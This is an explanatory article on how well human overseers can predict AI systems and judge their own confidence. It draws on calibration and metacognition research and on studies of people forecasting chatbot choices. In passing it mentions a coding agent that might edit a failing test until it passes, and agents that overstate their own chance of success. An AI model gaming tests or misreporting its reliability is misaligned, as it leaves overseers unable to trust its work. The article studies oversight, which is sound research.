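# Can human overseers learn to know when they cannot predict an AI system?

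## What it means to know the limits of one's own predictions

Human overseers check, approve or stop what an AI system does. They can rarely check everything, so they rely on predictions about which tasks usually go well and which requests need checking. They hold each prediction with some degree of confidence, which often determines whether they check further. Psychologists and meteorologists have long studied whether people's confidence is justified. Psychology experiments ask people to rate their confidence in their answers, and weather forecasters have had a standard score for theirs since 1950. Few researchers have yet studied this in people who predict AI systems, so much of the evidence comes from people judging something else, such as quiz answers, dots on a screen or the chance of rain.

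Developers who use coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a developer's machine, oversee them partly by approving or refusing the commands they ask to run. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 of these developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, even though a command can delete data and leave no trace in the finished code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% when the prompt came early in the session to about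 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so developers protecting their own work may do better.

Clicking "approve" doesn't reliably show what someone expected, though. A tester who let the dangerous command through may have read it and felt sure it was harmless, or may not have read it at all. Only the tester who felt sure was overconfident. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. To count the overconfident people, a researcher has to ask for their predictions and their confidence before the outcome is known.

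### Three questions behind one approval

Suppose an agent is trying to repair a failing test and asks to delete a folder of build files. The developer has to judge whether deleting the folder is a good idea, which depends on what it holds. The developer also has some expectation of what the agent will do once it has permission. They might expect it to rebuild the program and run the test again, or to give up on the repair and edit the test until it passes. This expectation is a behaviour forecast, a prediction of what an AI system will do or answer in a given case, or of whether it will succeed. This section is about how sure the developer should be of that forecast.

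Whether a developer can predict an agent's actions, whether those actions are good, and whether the developer knows which predictions are right are separate questions, and their answers can easily differ. A developer can predict very accurately that an agent will do something foolish. Another can see that a deletion is harmless but have no idea what the agent will try next. A third can be right about the agent eight times in ten but be unable to tell the correct predictions from the wrong ones.

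Behaviour forecasts also differ in how much the forecaster needs to know. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, gave people two tasks involving a model that answered questions about pictures. In Failure Prediction they guessed whether the model would answer correctly. In Knowledge Prediction they had to pick its exact answer from 1,000 possible answers. The model had no mechanism for counting and often answered "2" when a question began "How many". Somebody who knows that it counts badly can forecast failure on a picture of seven sheep, but would need to know about this habit to forecast the answer itself. Confidence of 60% is also close to a guess in the first task, which has two possible outcomes, but a strong claim in the second, which has 1,000.

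It also matters whose confidence a study measures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an engineer who wonders, before handing over a repair, how likely the agent is to succeed. The researchers asked the agents themselves, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. An engineer who believes the 77% makes the same error, but one who has learned to expect about one success in five avoids it. The agents' estimates measure how well AI systems judge themselves, so they cannot show which kind of engineer is more common.

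### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an overseer's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated overseer makes many forecasts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them come true. An overconfident overseer is right less often than their stated confidence implies. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher confidence to correct forecasts than to incorrect ones.

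A person can judge how often they are right without being able to tell which of their answers are right, and vice versa. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes somebody who learns a set of faces and names and correctly estimates that they got 75% of the pairs right, but is mistaken about which ones. Similarly, an overseer can be calibrated on average by tallying an agent's past surprises and predicting the same rate every time, without looking at the case in hand. To know which forecasts will fail, the overseer needs some sign in the case itself that distinguishes the risky ones, which a tally doesn't provide.

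Conversely, a person can be badly overconfident and still distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a quiz player who gets 60% of the answers right, and who rates every right answer 90% likely to be correct and every wrong one 80%. Anyone who knew how she used the ratings could identify every wrong answer and discard it.

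Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Discrimination is also called resolution, metacognitive sensitivity and type 2 sensitivity, and some writers call it "calibration". In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, a study of AI models' confidence in themselves, Moran and Whiting (2026) use "calibration" for whether confidence puts items in the right order. They note that other papers use it for the match between confidence and the rate of correct answers. A report that a method "improves calibration" may therefore refer to either property.

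### The Brier score and its parts

The usual way to grade probability forecasts comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for predictions of rain. Take the stated probability p, set the outcome o to 1 if the forecast came true and to 0 if it did not, and square the gap. The Brier score is the average over all N forecasts:

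Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, certainty that is wrong every time scores 1, and saying 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the figures in the 1950 paper run from 0 to 2.)

Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If a forecast really has a chance q of coming true and the overseer says p, the expected score is

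q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The overseer cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the score. Brier remarked that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

One number still mixes several things together. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take it apart. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated confidence. In each group, let n be the number of forecasts, P the confidence stated and f the share that came true, and let F be the share that came true over all N forecasts. Then

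Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = the sum over groups of (n/N) × (f − P)²
- resolution = the sum over groups of (n/N) × (f − F)²
- uncertainty = F × (1 − F)

Despite its name, reliability measures error. It is the gap between each confidence level and the share of forecasts at that level that came true, so a perfectly calibrated overseer has a reliability of 0. Resolution measures how much that share differs from the overall share at each confidence level. It lowers the score, and it is 0 when forecasts come true equally often at every confidence level. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of forecasts that come true, and it is largest, at 0.25, when that share is half.

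Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets these terms in a way that needs no formulas. Reliability is how much the score improves when each confidence level is replaced by the rate at which forecasts at that level came true. Resolution is how much better these relabelled forecasts score than a constant forecast of the average rate across all forecasts. Uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast.

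### Three overseers of the same AI

Suppose an AI system behaves as expected in 80 of 100 cases, and three overseers each predict that it will do so in every case. Overseer A reports 80% confidence every time. Overseer B reports 95% confidence in 60 of the cases, where 57 predictions are correct, and 57.5% in the other 40, where 23 are correct. Overseer C sorts the cases the same way as B but reports 100% confidence in the 60 and 90% in the 40.

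| Overseer | Average confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 80% | 0 | 0.034 | 0.16 | 0.126 |
| C | 96% | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A's 80 forecasts that came true miss by 0.2 and contribute 0.04 each, and the 20 that failed miss by 0.8 and contribute 0.64 each, so A's average score is 0.16. The largest part of C's score comes from the 17 forecasts of 90% that failed, which contribute 0.81 each.

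C has the worst Brier score of the three, but is as good as B at choosing which cases to check. If there is time to look closely at 40 cases, B and C both pick the 40 they felt less sure about and catch 17 of the 20 surprises. A has no basis for picking one case over another and can expect to catch 8. C's confidence figures are wrong but can be corrected. Replacing 100% with 95% and 90% with 57.5% makes them the same as B's. Changing A's figures would not help, because A gives every case 80% and any replacement would also apply to every case. Until C's figures are corrected, they can still do harm. Under an instruction to check anything below 85% confidence, C would check nothing.

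Forecasters like C exist. When Brier tabulated 85 real forecasts, rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it fell on only half of the occasions to which the forecasters had given 80% or more. Brier's advice was that they adjust their scale. The quiz player who says 90% and 80% is a more extreme case. Her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 she would get by saying 60% to everything, and after relabelling it would be 0. (Fleming and Lau suggest that she could raise her resolution by spreading her ratings more widely. Under Murphy's formula it is already at its ceiling, since only the grouping of the answers counts and the labels do not enter.)

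Relabelling needs a record of past forecasts, and 40 cases give only a rough idea of how often C's "90%" forecasts are right. Siegert notes that if an overseer uses nearly as many different confidence levels as there are forecasts, observed rates are a bad guide and a smoother correction works better. Relabelling also assumes that the AI stays the same, and a new version of the model could make the old record useless. Even so, calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. Li and Steyvers (2025) make the same point about the confidence of AI models in *Beyond Accuracy*, where they say that engineers can often repair calibration after the fact, whereas better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training. How training affects each in people is a separate empirical question, but calibration can improve without discrimination. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*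 (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of blood cells showed cancer, and one treatment improved their calibration with no specific gain in discrimination.

In the opening phase of that experiment, the novices classified about 70% of the cells correctly, with an average reliability of roughly 0.065 and a resolution between 0.047 and 0.059. Half the cells were cancerous, so uncertainty was 0.25, and the three terms combine to give a Brier score slightly above 0.25. The novices could tell the cells apart fairly well, but they scored no better than somebody who answered 50% every time, because their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of their skill. These were judgements about cells, and the figures for forecasts of AI behaviour could be quite different.

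Any comparison of such scores should account for how predictable the AI is and what counts as the outcome. Uncertainty, one part of the score, depends on the AI's predictability. If a system behaves as expected in 95 cases out of 100, its overseer can say 95% every time and score 0.0475, far better than B, while knowing nothing about which five cases will go wrong. The outcome can be defined as either the agent's success or the forecast's correctness, since an overseer who gives an agent a 30% chance of success is forecasting failure with 70% confidence. The Brier score is the same either way, but its parts can differ. Resolution computed on the agent's successes and failures shows how well people tell the two apart, and the blood-cell study treats its cells this way. Resolution computed on whether the forecasts were right shows how well people tell their good forecasts from their bad ones.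 The two agree for A, B and C because all three always forecast the same thing.

Discrimination matters because overall accuracy is too coarse a guide to a single case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives conditions under which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, and tests them on seven clinical studies. The gain depends on one party spotting and correcting the other's errors case by case. The paper cites an earlier proof that a rule based only on each party's overall accuracy cannot in general produce this gain. Overseer A has only an overall rate to go on. The clinicians in these studies were making their own diagnoses, not forecasting an AI, so the result carries over by analogy. The analogy is close, because an overseer who cannot tell where the AI will surprise them has no reason to check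 one case rather than another.

### Separating discrimination from skill

Resolution is one measure of discrimination, but psychologists mostly use others, which start from a table of four counts. If the 60 cases count as high confidence and the 40 as low, the table for B and C has 57 right and 3 wrong forecasts with high confidence, and 23 right and 17 wrong with low confidence. Confidence was high for 71% of the right forecasts, which psychologists call the type 2 hit rate, and for 15% of the wrong ones, which they call the type 2 false alarm rate. A "type 1" judgement is about the world, and a "type 2" judgement is about one's own judgement.

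With more than two levels of confidence, one can move the cutoff between high and low confidence from lenient to strict, calculate the two rates at each step, and plot them against each other. This gives the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right forecast carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The area is 0.5 for A, which is the value for pure guessing. It is 0.78 for both B and C because only the order of the confidence levels affects it.

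However, this area also grows when the forecasting itself gets easier. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who performs a two-choice task entirely by chance. Because this person's correct answers are luck, no amount of self-knowledge could help them tell those answers from the wrong ones. An overseer who scores low on discrimination may therefore be a poor judge of their own forecasts, or may just have little basis for making them.

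Meta-d′ (say "meta-d-prime") is meant to tell these apart. It builds on d′, a standard measure of how well someone separates two kinds of case, here those in which the AI will succeed and those in which it will fail. The measure is expressed as the strength of the evidence relative to its noise. Given a person's d′ and their bias towards one answer, signal detection theory can be used to calculate the type 2 curve that an ideal judge of their own forecasts would produce. Meta-d′ is the d′ that such an ideal judge would have needed to produce the person's actual curve. If d′ is 1.5 and meta-d′ is 1.05, the ratio is 0.7, and 30% of the evidence that went into the forecasts was lost when the person rated them. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency.

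*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 of these measures on six large sets of laboratory data, all from two-choice tasks and none about AI. Meta-d′ and the area under the type 2 curve both rose steeply when the task became easier. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ barely changed, and if anything fell slightly, so it mostly works as its inventors intended. However, with 50 trials per person, scores from the odd and even trials correlated at only 0.42 on average across the 17 measures, compared with 0.86 for 100 trials. Even with 400 trials, the ratio measured on one day agreed poorly with the ratio measured on another (a reliability of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). People's average confidence was much more stable from day to day, with a reliability above 0.86 regardless of the number of trials.

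This makes overseers hard to assess. A person's general level of confidence is stable and quick to measure, but any estimate of how well that confidence indicates whether they are right requires at least a hundred scored forecasts. Asking overseers once to rate their understanding of an AI system from one to ten does not avoid this difficulty. Fleming and Lau point out that when such a rating is wrong, nobody can know whether the person is generally overconfident or cannot distinguish their good judgements from their bad ones.

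## How people predict what an AI system will do

Few overseers know much about how a company trained its model, and that knowledge would rarely be enough to predict what the model will do in a particular case. They know more about people, so they can use projection, which means predicting an AI system by assuming that it resembles people in general or oneself. For example, a developer who wonders what a coding agent will do after it deletes a folder can ask what a sensible person would do in its place, or what they would do themselves, and expect the same of the agent.

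Projection is a reasonable first guess when a forecaster has no better information, because developers train language models on human writing and design chatbots to converse like people. But the guess is based on the task and on people, and hardly at all on the AI. Forecasters make it the same way whether or not it will be wrong, so they get no warning when it will fail. An easy sum, for example, looks just as easy to the overseer when the AI is about to get it wrong. A forecaster's confidence can still vary from case to case, but it varies with how well people would do.

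The experiments in this section directly study how people forecast AI behaviour, but the participants were members of the public, not professional overseers of AI systems.

### Predicting the choices of GPT-4o

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) examines decisions that have no correct answer, such as how much money to risk or give away. In January 2025 the researchers recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant first made nine choices with real money at stake: two gambles, a choice between earlier and later payment, four "dictator games" (in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger), a prisoner's dilemma, and a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess.

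The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when told to decide for a busy user. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions but did not know that the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A prediction within 10% of the true average earned them 10 cents.

| Decision | Average human choice | Average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, 35% chance to triple them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
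| Tokens bet out of 200, 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens given away out of 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 |
| Tokens given away out of 100, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Tokens given away out of 100, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 |
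| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants who gave more away themselves also expected the chatbot to give more away, and those who bet more expected it to bet more.

Participants might have just repeated answers they remembered giving, so the researchers added a tenth problem that nobody had played, a dictator game with 200 tokens. For each extra token out of 100 that participants had given away in the earlier game, their predictions for the new game were 0.85 tokens higher on average. Generosity in the earlier game explained 18% of the variation in these predictions, while choices in either gamble explained less than 4%. People seem to have based their predictions on a trait of their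 own, generosity, and not just on a remembered number.

In September 2025 another 300 participants made the same choices and predicted those of other people. They relied on their own choices about as much as the first group had, but their average predictions were far more accurate. In the 100-token dictator game, people gave away 20 tokens and the average prediction was 24. The first group had missed GPT-4o's choice in the same game by 17 tokens. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in age and took part months apart, but it suggests that people use much the same method to predict AI as to predict each other, and that the method works better for predicting people.

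### Anthropomorphic projection and self-projection

He and colleagues separate two errors. Anthropomorphic projection is the assumption that the AI will choose as people do on average. Self-projection is the assumption that it will choose as the forecaster would. If b is the AI's choice minus the average human choice, their model is

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × b

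The parameter r is the share of the gap between AI and people that forecasters anticipate. An r of 1 means they anticipate the whole gap, and lower values mean stronger anthropomorphic projection. The parameter ρ is the weight they put on their own choice, and it is 0 if they do not self-project.

Suppose people give away 30 tokens out of 100 on average and the AI gives 50, so b is 20. Let r be 0.15 and ρ be 0.4, which are typical of the experiment. A forecaster who would give 10 tokens predicts 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.15 × 20 = 25. A forecaster who would give 50 predicts 41. The average prediction across the population is 33, because the effects of self-projection by generous and ungenerous people cancel out. The generous forecaster is closer to the truth only because the AI is generous too. Each prediction includes only 3 tokens of the 20-token gap, and if r were 0, the predictions would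 not depend on the AI's actual behaviour.

Across the nine problems, estimates of r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and estimates of ρ from 0.15 to 0.49. He and colleagues could rule out an r of 0.5 or more in every problem. Their estimate of r compares distances and ignores direction, so it overstates how well participants did on the first gamble. In that gamble, GPT-4o bet much less than people did, while participants expected it to bet slightly more. Putting the averages directly into the formula gives an r of about −0.2 for that problem, compared with the published 0.15.

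### How better alignment can leave users worse off

Misjudging an AI does harm only when someone acts on the judgement, so He et al. analyse a person who must act but does not know the details of the problem. The person can take a default action, spend effort studying the details, or delegate to the AI. The loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the ideal one.

Suppose the default action loses 100 on average, and the AI's action is always 51 away from the ideal, so delegating loses 51², or 2,601. Somebody with an r of 0.2 perceives a gap of only 10.2 and expects to lose 104. That is worse than the default, so they don't delegate. A new version then narrows the gap to 49. Delegating now loses 2,401, but this person expects to lose only 9.8², or 96. They therefore delegate whenever studying the problem would lose them more than 96, and they lose 2,401 where they would previously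 have lost at most 100. The AI has become better aligned in every case, but its user is worse off. Somebody who perceived the gap accurately would have turned down both versions.

This result comes from a simple model, and the experiment did not measure delegation. The result also depends on the AI still being much worse than the default. Once the gap falls below 10, delegating beats the default. But the result identifies a risky period in which an AI is good enough that people who underestimate its errors will delegate to it, even though they would still do better with the default.

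Self-projection can leave a user with more unusual taste better off, because the mismatch with the AI is large enough to notice. Suppose the AI matches the average person perfectly and ρ is 0.4. A user whose ideal action lies 16 from the average expects to lose (0.6 × 16)², or about 92, by delegating. This user sometimes delegates, and then actually loses 256. A user who lies 17 from the average expects to lose about 104, so never delegates and never loses more than 100.

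### Forecasting success from human difficulty

Many forecasts of an AI's behaviour are about whether it will succeed at a task. In these forecasts, projection means assuming that whatever people find hard is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty for people.

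Participants tried to solve ten of these problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT (911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (222 participants) had answered each one correctly. Forecasts about ChatGPT fell by 0.32 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty, about half as much as forecasts about people. Participants gave ChatGPT around a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although it did about equally well on both.

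Participants' forecasts for ChatGPT were well calibrated on average, at 80% against a real success rate of 82%, but 43% of the forecasts were exactly 100%. If ChatGPT got 82% of those problems right too, the forecasts of 100% had a Brier score of 0.18, worse than the 0.148 that forecasting 82% each time would have given. Dreyfuss and Raux found that forecasts were somewhat higher on problems ChatGPT got right, but this relationship was much weaker than for forecasts about people.

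Projection also affects what people conclude from an answer they have seen. Strong and weak students will both solve an easy problem, so failing it is much better evidence of ability level than solving it. On a hard problem, success is the better evidence. Participants applied this logic to ChatGPT. After seeing it solve a problem, they raised their forecast for another problem by about 8 points more if the solved problem was 50 points harder. After seeing it fail, they lowered their forecast by about 4 points less if the failed problem was 50 points harder. This reasoning suits people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

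How human an AI appears also affects people's predictions. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign problems to an AI or to a human. The AI solved 66% of both an easy and a hard set, while humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard one, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. After 60 practice rounds, 34% of the 59 participants who saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a name and a human-like logo, gave it both sets, compared with 15% of the 58 who saw it presented as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 55% found the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the Morgan group was also more likely to give the AI both sets, but the share who found the best policy did not differ in the same way. The researchers attribute the lack of this second difference to participants misjudging how hard the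 two sets were for people.

People also react to how human a mistake looks. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real exchanges with a parenting chatbot, which answers from a stock of human-checked advice and sometimes answers the wrong question. Each participant saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. Half saw understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger ones, such as advice on brands of baby food. Separate raters had found the two kinds equally useless, but the strange mistakes lowered participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more. Of those who saw the strange mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact useful. Conversely, overseers may trust an AI too much if its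 mistakes look human.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of inference across many more subjects. They call it the human generalization function, which gives the probability people assign to a model getting one question right after seeing its answer to another. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

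For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their beliefs. The changes they did make followed regular patterns, and a small language model trained on the survey could predict fairly well from the text of two questions whether a belief would change. Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones.

People choose what to use a model for, so their generalisations about its abilities affect how well it performs in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and a second that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well on every question. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, while using the first only for arithmetic, and the second will then make more mistakes.

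The researchers tested whether this happens with real models by comparing the results of eight models with the beliefs people would have formed after seeing one answer. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best for a user who relies on a model whenever its chance of being right seems above 50%. For a user who requires 99%, GPT-4 came last, behind much smaller models. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

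The reversal is slight, however. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392. Nearly all of the score at that threshold depends on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people gave each of the eight models, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. These beliefs were also simulated estimates based on the survey, since nobody in it had watched GPT-4 in particular. The scores are better evidence that people fail to foresee any model's errors than that the largest model is worst.

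A smaller comparison by Vafa and colleagues bears more directly on discrimination. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and forecast whether the same source would get another question right. Accuracy rose steadily with respondents' confidence when the source was a person, but the relationship was less clear when it was an AI. Because respondents did not know which was which, their attitudes to AI cannot explain why their confidence was less useful for predicting the AI. The comparison used only two subjects and 585 pairs of questions, so it needs repeating on a larger scale.

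### Errors on easy and hard tasks

If people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, they should lose more trust in an AI that fails at easy tasks than in one that fails at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

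The average bid fell as people saw more errors, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the difference between easy and hard errors was clear only among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, and only when they had seen five errors.

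This counts against a strong version of the projection account, but several details of the experiment reduce the conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux. The diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, so the errors formed an obvious block at one end, and participants saw a summary afterwards. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI whose errors follow a different pattern from a human's, as long as the pattern is clear. The main test also used average bids, which would not reveal that a participant had learned exactly where the tool failed and bid less on those diagrams but more on the others. On a separate questionnaire, easy errors did lower people's expectations of AI significantly more than hard ones. The main test's estimate is also imprecise enough that easy errors could still matter about as much as two additional errors.

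### Which of these studies recorded confidence

| Study | What people forecast | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | A chatbot's average choice | A single number, without confidence |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Whether ChatGPT solved a problem | A probability |
| Vafa and colleagues | Whether a model would answer correctly | A probability, before and after seeing another answer |
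| Anthis and colleagues | Whether a tool would draw a diagram correctly | Yes-or-no guesses, then bids |

The experiment by He and colleagues shows that people forecast badly, but it included no confidence ratings, so it leaves open whether they were overconfident. The bids are only an indirect sign of confidence. A bid of 25 cents for a 50-cent prize suggests the bidder saw a 50% chance of success, but participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and cautious people bid less whatever they believe. Only the stated probabilities can be checked for calibration and discrimination.

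### Newer models and more experienced users

The language models in these experiments are all old by now, and one could object that newer ones behave more as people expect, so projection increasingly gives the right answer. He and colleagues accept this for anthropomorphic projection. Future models may well match people's average expectations, in which case b shrinks and it no longer matters how much of the gap people foresee.

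They argue that self-projection should persist because people with different tastes predict the same response differently, and they cannot all be right. If the AI in the earlier example gives away exactly 30 tokens, like the average person, the forecaster who would give 10 now predicts 22, and the one who would give 50 predicts 38. Both miss by 8, and no improvement in the AI's choice can make both right.

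The argument is sound for choices that depend on preferences, such as how much risk an agent should take before it stops to ask, but it has little bearing on whether a sum is correct. Some self-projection would also be accurate if the AI adapted to its user. He and colleagues reply that the bias then concerns the parts of the user's preferences or situation that the AI cannot observe.

Their data do not suggest that more capable models are easier to predict. They gave the same problems to three other models and found that people's predictions matched the two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, better than the two larger ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the larger models, bet all 100 tokens in the gamble where people had expected the chatbot to bet 36. Four models from 2024 are too few to establish a trend, though, and a difference between small and large models may not hold between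 old and new ones.

He and colleagues found no evidence that familiarity with AI helps people predict its choices. People who used generative AI at least two days a week projected their own choices onto it about as much as other participants did, and their predictions were no more accurate. The estimate for self-projection is imprecise, so a moderate reduction remains possible, from a typical ρ of 0.4 to about 0.25. These users had also presumably seldom seen a chatbot play dictator games, so the result applies to general experience with AI, not to practice at making these predictions.

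Even if newer models match overseers' expectations more often, overseers would still project those expectations onto them in the remaining cases, and nothing would indicate which cases those are.

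## What makes overseers feel sure without making them right

An overseer cannot check a forecast of what an AI system will do until the system acts. Psychologists usually hold that people infer how confident to be in such a forecast from cues, such as how easily it came to mind, how fluently an explanation reads, whether the reasons form a plausible story, or what probability appears on a screen. These cues are often useful when judging people, because somebody who can explain a subject clearly usually knows something about it.

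AI systems produce the cues that make overseers feel sure even when the systems are wrong. Suppose a coding agent proposes deleting a folder of build files and adds that the next build will recreate them. That explanation sounds just as plausible if the folder also contains the only copy of the test data.

A cue helps overseers tell right forecasts from wrong ones only if it is stronger when the forecast is right. If it is equally strong either way, it just raises confidence. Suppose 60% of a developer's forecasts come true and the developer is 60% confident in each, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. If the agent's fluent explanations raise the developer's confidence in each forecast to 85%, the score worsens to about 0.30, even though the developer is right just as often.

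### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures.

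Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list the causes Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding, which also apply to AI systems. People who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together. They overestimate how well they will remember what they have observed, and they have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain. They also seldom have to explain a complex system, so they seldom discover the gaps in their understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people asked whether they know how a device works may instead answer the easier question of whether they can operate it. A developer who uses a coding agent every day knows how to operate it, but may not know what it will do when a test keeps failing.

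Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in 40 people they guided through the study and 107 online workers. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default and shading that showed how much each detail about the borrower had contributed to the estimate. From these they had to work out how the model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) explains that this meant asking participants to apply their understanding. Such shading does not show how details interact. One detail may matter greatly for one borrower and hardly at all for another, so a person can easily form a rule from a few cases that fails on the next.

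*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared how well people felt they could predict an algorithm with how well they actually did. Explanations like those in the loan study made people feel they could predict the effect of changing one detail, even though they hadn't seen the information they would need to do so. Explanations of what would have changed the result may even have made people worse at predicting the algorithm than no explanation. The results were preliminary, and both studies predate chatbots that explain themselves in fluent prose.

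### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Hong and Roth (2026) ran the most direct test with a language model in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen a model's answer can predict its answers to altered versions of the question. Their 28 participants, all student volunteers, saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023) and a follow-up question. They had to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up, even if they thought that answer was wrong, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase they also saw the model's explanation.

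Average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
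| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

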